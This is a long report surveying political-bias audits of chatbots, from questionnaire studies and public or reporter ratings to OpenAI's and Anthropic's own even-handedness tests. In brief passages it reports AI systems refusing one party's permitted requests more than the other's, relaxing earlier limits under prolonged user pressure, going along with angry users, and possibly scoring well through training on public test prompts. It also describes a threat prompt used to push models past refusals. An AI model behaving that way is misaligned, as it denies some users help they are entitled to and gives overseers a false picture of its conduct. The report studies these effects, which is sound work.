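Many chatbots won't choose an option unless the auditor forces them to. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass on language models and found that 10 had forced the model to choose. In their own tests, four of ten models gave no usable answers unless forced to choose. In a sample of unusable answers, 95 percent included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 percent presented arguments for both sides.

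The team tried to get answers by adding threats such as "or I will lose my job". This worked on some models, but GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers. Forcing a choice is a problem for an audit of default answers, because the company may have trained the model to present both sides. The test discards that behavior and records a position that an ordinary user might never see. Sakhawat and colleagues also required a choice on every proposition, although two of their tests allowed "neutral" when the model could not reasonably judge the statement.

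The forced choices did not reliably match what models wrote in free text. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions were toward the right, and most changes on social propositions were toward the libertarian side. The test was still somewhat artificial because the prompts required a clear stance.

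The format affects some newer models' scores more than others'. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had models write short essays on the same propositions and used another model to rate the essays. GPT-4o received an economic score of −0.4, compared with −2.8 in the multiple-choice audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, although the two teams may have tested different versions of the model. GPT-5 mini scored −6.2 and −5.9 in the two audits, so the format made little difference to its score.

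Debevc and colleagues found that turning on Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a question before answering, moved its economic scores 0.33 points to the left on average. Free text therefore doesn't always make a model look more moderate, though part of the shift may be due to the different sampling settings used in the two modes.

### Direction and size

The direction of the lean survives most changes of test, at least on economic and cultural questions. The clearest evidence comes from the three tests that Sakhawat and colleagues gave to the same models. The other two, SapplyValues and 8 Values, have separate scales for cultural questions and for government authority. Four of the 26 models illustrate the results:

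| Model | Compass, economic (negative = left) | SapplyValues, economic (negative = left) | 8 Values, equality (above 50 = left) | Compass, social (negative = libertarian) | SapplyValues, authority (negative = libertarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −2.0 | 76 | −6.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −1.7 | 65 | −5.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −3.7 | 67 | −7.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 48 | −5.8 | −4.4 |

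All 26 models scored as economically left on the Political Compass, and all but Grok 4 also did so on the other two tests. All 26 scored as culturally progressive on both tests that measure cultural views separately. But the economic scores on the Compass and SapplyValues correlated at only 0.55, so a model that scores especially far left on one may score as fairly moderate on the other.

The evidence that models are libertarian is weaker. On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 models scored slightly or moderately authoritarian, although 23 were on the liberty side of 8 Values. The Compass's social scores barely correlated with the SapplyValues authority scores but did correlate with cultural progressivism. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the Compass's social axis mainly measures cultural attitudes.

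Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the Political Compass with questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used 30 versions of each prompt, some of which reversed the statement's political meaning. For each side, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed with its statements from the share that agreed. The final score was

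(score for right-wing statements − score for left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (fully left) to +1 (fully right). A model that agrees with every statement scores 0 because its support for the two sides cancels out.

Post-trained models leaned left on both sets of questions, but the Compass exaggerated the lean of some, notably GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was close to the center. Models without post-training were near zero on average, and even the direction of their lean was unreliable. One of them could look moderately left-wing or strongly right-wing depending on how the researchers introduced the statement.

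A test's wording can affect its result, as two statements about welfare show. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. A person could sensibly believe both, but a test that included only one of these statements would record only half of that view.

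Even a stable score may not predict how a model handles other political tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues also had their 26 models rate the slant of about 1,000 news articles. A model's economic score had almost no correlation with its errors on economic news (r = 0.065). Each article's reference rating was simply its outlet's rating, so this crude comparison may have missed a real connection. But an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot writes equally good essays for both sides of the minimum wage debate would do better to request those essays than to rely on a questionnaire score.

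## Audits with everyday political requests

Auditors can ask a chatbot questions a voter might ask, or give it something to write, and then judge whether the text is slanted. Such text is closer to what users see than answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire, but it has no scoring key. Auditors have used members of the public, a newspaper reporter and other language models as judges, and their judgments differ.

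### Answers judged by the public

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge how AI models answer political questions. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people then compared pairs of anonymized answers, making 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

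Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture* that people judged whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and that the team averaged their judgments for each model. Suppose a judgment counts as −1 for a slant toward Democrats, +1 for a slant toward Republicans and 0 for no slant. If 50 of 100 people rated an answer about the minimum wage −1, 40 rated it 0 and 10 rated it +1, it would score −0.4. An answer would score 0 if nobody saw a slant, but also if half the people saw a left slant and half saw a right one, so the average means little without separate ratings from Democrats and Republicans.

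Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest. The average perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

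The ranking changed when the team tested the major models available by late summer 2025. People rated Grok as the most left-slanted and only Gemini as close to neutral. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five main models. That agreement is the strongest part of the evidence, because partisan suspicion can't explain why Democrats would find answers too favorable to their own side.

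When asked whether to keep the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer favoring abolition on the grounds of fairness and the value of human life. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility that executions deter crime, and people judged it left-slanted. They judged Gemini's answer neutral and Amazon Nova's fairly right-slanted.

When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the perceived slant shrank most among Republicans, and people found the answers better and more trustworthy. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty contained strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remain divided.

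However, the neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and people may have favored them partly for this vocabulary rather than just their content. A chatbot could call an issue complex and still present good arguments for only one side.

In the later data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality. This is evidence against the idea that people mainly want a chatbot to take their side, though someone who likes an answer may be more likely to call it unslanted. The study covers only direct questions that give no hint of the user's politics. Harrison also notes that surveys this large cost too much to repeat regularly.

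### Thirty questions in thirty words

In June 2026, the Washington Post ran a much cheaper test with 30 questions written by researchers. According to Schorr (2026) in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the newspaper switched off personalization and told six models to answer each question in 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

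| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, so Arya's result shows that a company's description of its model is a poor guide to the model's answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public views.

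With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, a slight left lean that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and 1 right-only answer, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

But a 30-word answer leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on two of the models, removing its restrictions one after another. The last step also dropped what the paper calls fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, keeping only questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one.

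| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No standing instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The standing instructions contained nothing political. Besides the word limit, they specified ninth-grade language and no title for "the essay". Follow-up tests suggested that the word "essay" made answers more one-sided, perhaps because essays often argue a case, but the difference was within the margin of error.

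The headline figure of 80 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what ChatGPT's users see. GPT-5.5 may still have favored one side, because an answer can mention both sides and prefer one. When the same author had two newer models rescore the final set of answers for such a preference, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-of-center answers were moderate, and only 10.5 percent of all its answers were solidly left-wing.

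Those scores come from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI and Anthropic also make. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post's reporter on which sides were mentioned in 178 of 180 answers, but it is harder to judge how much an answer favors one side.

### Writing tasks and party advice in Scandinavia

Many people use chatbots to write, and a model that answers a direct question cautiously may still write a one-sided speech on the same subject. *IssueBench* (2025) made it possible to test this on a large scale by combining 212 political issues with 3,916 templates for writing requests, taken from real chatbot conversations.

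For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues translated 77 of these templates into Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election, including templates for speeches, opinion pieces, policy briefs and social media captions. They combined the templates with 107 proposals, most of them from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters to parties. Each request came in a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable.

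Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), with refusals separate. A model's position on a proposal is the average grade of its texts in response to the neutral requests. When asked 77 times to write about introducing a third legal gender, Grok produced 11 texts that only supported it, 1 that mostly did, 25 neutral ones, 17 that mostly opposed it, 20 that only opposed it and 3 refusals. Its position is

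(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The researchers then measured each model's distance from each party. The Green Party fully supports this proposal (+2), so Grok is 2.46 from the Greens. The Social Democrats fully oppose it (−2), so Grok is 1.54 from them. The overall distance is the average over the 97 proposals on which all eight parties had a recorded position.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party of the left bloc, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. However, the differences between parties were all too small to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes this as no clear preference for any party.

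The distance measure favors parties with mild positions, so "middle" needs careful interpretation. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, and its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's opinions. It would be nearest to whichever party most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whatever its ideology. ChatGPT's model comes close to this case because, for 77 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts were neutral.

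Grok differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It was also more favorable than the others to prison sentences for children and to deporting foreigners for minor offenses. Overall, it was as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party, as to the Social Democrats.

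The models also tended to support whatever the request was about. In the neutral version, none of them wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The wording of the requests may partly explain this, because the researchers' example of a neutral request asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the law on gender recognition, although these proposals come from opposite sides of the same dispute. Agreeableness could explain those scores, but not Grok's −0.46 and +1.92 on the same proposals, since a merely agreeable model would have supported both.

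Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking Gemini's grades against human ones, so they could have missed a bias that Gemini shared with the models it graded. They also sent every request without conversation history.

Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at CAISA, Denmark's national center for AI in society, reached a harsher verdict in an audit from February and March 2026. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, they tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from Danish candidate questionnaires. All the models landed at or left of the center, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

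The team then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to the questionnaire and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the center and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice, although all three are established parties on the right.

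A left–right score would miss most of this because the favored parties come from across the spectrum. A conservative voter could receive a right-wing recommendation and still never hear of the party that fits best. The models had no background material on Danish politics, so missing information may explain some of the pattern. A chatbot that searches the web might do better or worse. Candidates' opinions tend to be more consistent than those of ordinary voters, which should have made the task easier.

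### Partisan sources in voting advice

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, examined which candidates chatbots with web search recommend and which pages they use. The team asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging.

Grok recommended the Republican candidate in 92 percent of its answers about the midterms and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A district's partisan leaning made limited difference. GPT recommended the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok recommended the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

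Grok's searches often returned nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. But they also returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23 percent, and Musk's social network X for 41 percent. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed that some of Grok's requests contained added instructions that the user could not see.

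Search clearly affected whether Grok would choose at all. The partisan sites may also have caused it to choose Republicans, but this is less certain because the three remaining answers are too few for a comparison, and a model that already leans conservative might search for conservative pages. An auditor could separate the effect of the pages from the model's own lean by giving Grok and GPT the same fixed set of pages.

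OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to the 97 percent figure, as is the fact that the prompt ruled out a balanced answer. Still, some people will ask a chatbot exactly this question, and an audit of the consumer product could measure how often it answers with a name.

### Why the verdicts differ

Four of these audits included Grok, and it looks like a different product in each.

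| When | Task | Judge | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2025 | Answer political questions | American public | Most left-slanted of the major models |
| June 2026 | Answer in 30 words | One reporter | 40% left only, 33% right only |
| July–August 2026 | Write Swedish texts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Level between the Social Democrats and the Moderates |
| October 2026 | Name a candidate, with web search | None needed | Republican in 92% of answers |

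Grok may have moved to the right during that year. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, points out that Musk has said he wants Grok to agree more with his views. But the version, the task, the judge and sometimes the country changed from row to row, so the table cannot show how much of the shift came from the model. Measuring that would require repeating the same test on each new version.

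How left-wing a chatbot seems depends partly on where a country's political center lies. In most English-speaking countries other than the United States, even many conservatives accept public health care, so a chatbot that recommends it sounds left-wing mainly to Americans. Bruinsma and colleagues note that when researchers applied the *IssueBench* method to American parties, every model leaned toward the Democrats. They suggest that the same kind of text looks more moderate in Sweden because Swedish politics as a whole is further to the left. The number of parties also matters. A model must usually be closer to one party when there are only two, but it can be nearly the same distance from all of them when there are eight.

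The task itself can make a response one-sided. A word limit leaves little room for the opposing view, and an instruction to pick a candidate rules it out. When a user asks for an argument in favor of something, a one-sided response is appropriate. In the Swedish study, between 83 and 93 percent of texts supported a proposal when the request called it a good idea, and at least 97 percent opposed it when the request called it a bad one. Users who say what they want will therefore mostly get it, and a model's own lean matters more for those who don't.

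Judges can disagree about a single text because they look for different things. Suppose a chatbot gives four reasons to raise the minimum wage and one reason not to. Under the Post's rules, the answer counts as balanced because it contains both sides. Under the Swedish scheme, it would probably be rated "mostly pro". Members of the public might well see a slant toward Democrats. Hall adds that language models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings, which is a reason to check any automated judge against human ratings before relying on it.

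### Accuracy and balance

One objection to all of these audits is that an answer may be one-sided because the evidence is. The Decoder argues that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that asking a chatbot to give both sides equal weight would distort the facts. The author who repeated the Post's test gives tariffs as an example. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, so a chatbot that is skeptical of them is not necessarily siding with the Democrats.

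For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The training data covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple general knowledge, and the team removed the little political content it found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

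Left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training data, and the gap was usually larger in larger models. The researchers suspected that true statements might share some phrasing with left-leaning ones. A simple model that saw only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for only one of the four datasets, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

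The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that the models lean left because the truth does. If evidence were driving the scores, climate change should show one of the largest gaps. In the team's regression, the left's advantage was about 0.07 points on climate change and 0.23 on labor unions, where much of the dispute is about whose interests should come first. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty, and the two sides were almost level on the minimum wage. The models were small and only score text, so the lean may not carry over to a current chatbot.

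The better reply to the objection is that many test questions have no factual answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose topics on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree because they value different things. Research on deterrence cannot settle whether a murderer deserves to die, so the evidence does not explain why the Alibaba model left out victims' families.

This reply works less well for the Post's questions, some of which mix fact and value or are loaded. One, on whether government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", implies that conservatives oppose academic freedom. On the question about conquering territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favor, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's scoring counts that as balance, but it is hard to see why a chatbot should lose points for omitting that argument.

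A balanced answer can also be plainly wrong. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed this. Hall, who recounts this, wants developers to test separately whether a model can distinguish questions of evidence from questions of value. *IssueBench* also accepts that a model should take a consistent stance on some issues.

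Auditors could sort their questions into matters of evidence and matters of values before they see any answers, although people will dispute the sorting. Many questions would have to be split. For example, how many jobs a minimum wage increase would eliminate is a matter of evidence, but whether higher pay for most low-wage workers would justify that loss is a matter of values.

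## What AI companies test and publish about their own models

Outside auditors see only the answers they collect, but the companies that build chatbots can also test a model before its release and sample real conversations afterward. Some publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their tests in the most detail.

The companies have a political reason to publish good scores. Fortune (2025) connects Anthropic's test with accusations from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and with a federal order on AI purchasing. Tech Policy Press describes AI companies as defending themselves against attacks from the right.

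### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic are written from different political positions. The topics come from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles.

The neutral question about the Mexican border covers security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants who arrive there, and the mildly conservative one is what the biggest costs of an open border are. The other two questions are emotionally charged. One describes border policy as racist and mentions dying children, and the other describes immigration as an invasion.

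OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wants, then used GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, as the grader. The grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

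OpenAI's test scores each fault in an answer, then gives the whole answer a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (strong bias). OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower, which would put them between 0.07 and 0.10.

That reduction may be larger than it sounds, because even the reference answers don't score 0. If they scored a hypothetical 0.05, a drop from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the bias a model could realistically avoid.

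An average bias score of 0.1 could mean a slight slant in every answer or a severe one in every tenth answer. In OpenAI's breakdown, the bias appears to be concentrated in answers to charged questions, where the models showed "moderate" bias. They stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplified language.

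The score also doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that always erred to the left could get the same score as one that erred equally often to each side. The closest OpenAI comes to a directional result is its finding that charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. This may be because the models go along more readily with angry liberal users, or because the liberal questions, which don't exactly mirror the conservative ones, are more provocative.

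Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mostly targets ChatGPT's behavior. The five faults OpenAI measures do amount to a working definition. But a chatbot could stop giving personal opinions and use calmer language while still choosing better arguments for one side, and only the measure of one-sided coverage is designed to detect that.

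### What 0.01 percent means

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias. In July 2025, the company said ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message gets one response, 0.01 percent would be about 250,000 responses a day, or about 91 million a year.

Neither the tiny percentage nor the huge count shows how ChatGPT handles politics, because most conversations are about something else. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. A more useful figure would be

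biased share of political responses = biased share of all responses / political share of all responses

OpenAI did not publish the share of ChatGPT conversations that are political, but Anthropic has published figures for Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations in the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. The table shows what OpenAI's upper limit of 0.01 percent for biased responses would mean if ChatGPT had the same mix of conversations and all of those responses fell within the category shown.

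| Where the biased responses occur | Share of all responses | Biased share within the category, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy and social issues | 5.75% | 0.17%, or 1 in 575 |
| Elections and voting | 0.51% | 2.0%, or 1 in 51 |
| A narrower set of disputes (invented) | 0.1% | 10%, or 1 in 10 |

These figures are rough because ChatGPT's users may differ from Claude's and one conversation can contain many responses. But they show how much the rate of bias depends on which conversations are counted. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations. If they were equally rare on ChatGPT, it could give a biased answer to every one and still have an overall rate of about 0.01 percent.

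The share of conversations that involve politics also varies with the calendar. On Election Day 2026, about 10 percent of US Claude conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Biased responses could therefore make up a larger share of all responses during an election even if the model stayed the same.

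OpenAI did not publish its sample size or the score at which it counted a response as biased. Finding no biased responses among 30,000 would be enough to support "less than 0.01 percent" with 95 percent confidence, but if the sample had the same mix of topics as Claude's conversations, only about 150 of those responses would concern elections. Since the reference answers score above 0, OpenAI must have tolerated some measured bias, and a stricter cutoff would have produced a higher rate.

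### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic published its test in November 2025. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the prompts in each pair approach a topic from opposing political sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican health care policies. The nine types of task include persuasive essays, funny stories, questions about evidence and questions about the model's opinion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first is even-handedness, which means that both answers in a pair are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The second is whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, for example in a sentence beginning with "however". The third is whether the model refuses to answer.

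| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic calls the differences among the top four very small. The comparison with the others is uneven because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so ChatGPT might have scored differently from GPT-5's 89 percent.

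Meta and Anthropic reported very different results for Llama 4. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it said Llama refused fewer than 2 percent of debated political and social questions and showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did. Anthropic found a 9 percent refusal rate and scored Llama 30 points below Grok on even-handedness. The companies could both be right, since they used different questions and measures, but someone who read only Meta's announcement would have had a much better impression of Llama than someone who read only Anthropic's results.

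Anthropic published more of its test than OpenAI did. It released the prompts and the grader's instructions, so anyone can repeat the test, change the criteria or add a model. OpenAI's report contains ten sample questions and a shortened version of its grading instructions, which is enough to understand the method but not to repeat it. Anthropic also publicly corrected an error eleven days after publication, raising Sonnet 4.5's figure for acknowledging opposing views from 28 to 35 percent.

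### Models that grade models

With six models and 1,350 pairs, Anthropic had 16,200 answers to grade. It had previously done a smaller version of this test by hand, but a full version done that way would have taken too much labor. A model can apply the same written criteria to every answer in much less time, but it may repeat a mistake throughout.

To check for this, Anthropic had other models grade some of the answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94 percent of the time, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 92 percent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85 percent of the time.

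Agreement of 92 percent is less impressive when nearly every pair passes. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90 percent. Two graders who each passed a random 90 percent of pairs, without reading them, would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82 percent of pairs. On that assumption, the two real graders covered a little more than half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. The human figure might be barely better than chance, although Anthropic doesn't report how many pairs the people passed. If so, the criteria leave a lot to interpretation, and the models' consistency could come from sharing one interpretation.

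Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. The scores given by Sonnet and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing views. The correlations are based on only six models, so one unusual model can change them substantially.

That unusual model was Llama 4. In an appendix on a sample of 250 prompts, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude marked as failing. For example, if a supporter of a $15 minimum wage got the essay they asked for and an opponent got only a polite remark that the issue is complicated, GPT-5 might pass the pair because both answers seem helpful and neutral, while Claude would fail it because the opponent got no essay. GPT-5 was also more likely to pass pairs in which both sides got real help but one side's argument was more persuasive.

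Claude's stricter reading is closer to what the two users would care about. It also means Llama's 66 percent depends partly on the choice of grader. There is little sign that Claude simply favored Anthropic's models, because it ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. But Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and then measures even-handedness, so its models are likely to do better on this test than on one built around a standard Anthropic doesn't train for.

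OpenAI's test has a similar problem, and OpenAI reports no comparable check with a rival company's grader. It checked its grader's scores against the reference answers, so if those answers leaned slightly to one side, the grader could learn to score that lean as objective. Ratings from Democrats and Republicans would be a better check, particularly since Andrew Hall has found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's.

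### Good scores and one-sided answers

A chatbot can do well on paired prompts, which ask it to argue each side, and still give one-sided answers to questions that don't ask for either side. It may write equally strong essays for the two campaign volunteers, yet give mostly reasons for the raise when a third person asks whether Congress should approve it.

In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of prompt pairs but acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its answers. Someone who requests a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a fault. But it means that the 94 percent mostly reflects how equally the model helps people who have already picked a side.

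Results for Grok also differ between studies. Grok 4 scored 96 percent in Anthropic's test, but earlier in 2025, Americans in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall perceived xAI's models as the second most left-slanted, after OpenAI's. Gemini did well in both. GPT-5 scored 89 percent in Anthropic's test, but its successor, GPT-5.5, gave only the left-leaning side in most of its 30-word answers to the Washington Post.

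OpenAI's test should be better at finding such slants, since it includes neutral questions and penalizes one-sided coverage, but OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral questions. This result may differ from those of outside audits because the public notices slants that OpenAI's criteria miss. Some outside tests may also have produced the one-sidedness themselves, as the Post's word limit did. Members of the public could help settle this by rating the same answers that OpenAI's grader scored, but OpenAI has released only a few examples.

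Both self-tests also focus on the United States. OpenAI began with American English, though it reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Anthropic mostly used current American disputes. It also gave every topic equal weight, so a major election issue counts the same as one few voters care about.

Long conversations are another gap. Anthropic tested single answers to short prompts, but a user can argue with a chatbot for an hour. In other areas, Anthropic has found large differences between single answers and conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, responded harmlessly to 99.3 percent of single risky requests about suicide and self-harm. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60 percent of longer conversations on the subject (plus or minus 14 points). Claude.ai's system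 prompt raised that figure to 94 percent.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a single bad reply fails a whole conversation. Political conversations may also go differently. Even so, the same reviewers saw the model relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation, and a chatbot that gives a balanced first answer could likewise give in after the user's tenth objection.

### What the 2026 reports add

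A system card is a document published with a new model that describes the model's training, tests and known problems. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic repeated the test with the same numbers of pairs, topics and task types, again using a Claude model as the grader. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3 percent of pairs, compared with 94.9 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

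The number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to about 23 in a set of 1,350. Anthropic attributes the improvement to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. The refusal rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. With the Claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models and acknowledged opposing views more often than any of them.

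In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for three more models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the largely automated website The Stochastic Parrot. The article reports that a check of five Anthropic pages did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind the score.

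The site then ran its own test with 36 pairs and had models from two other companies grade the answers. Sonnet 5.5 passed 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 passed 34 or 35, depending on the grader. These scores are consistent with Anthropic's result but support it only weakly, because a model that passed 34 of 36 pairs could have a true pass rate as low as 82 percent.

The site's repeated requests were more informative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of one email request in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 percent of the time. This is only one request, and a test with many pairs will usually produce a few such gaps by chance, but repeating a suspicious pair is an easy way to check whether a refusal was a fluke.

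Scores of 98 or 99 percent make it hard to tell good models apart. They may also reflect training on the tests. OpenAI built its evaluation for training as well as testing, and any company can train a model on Anthropic's public prompts. Testing a model on prompts its developers have never seen would show whether it has become more even-handed or only better at the existing tests.

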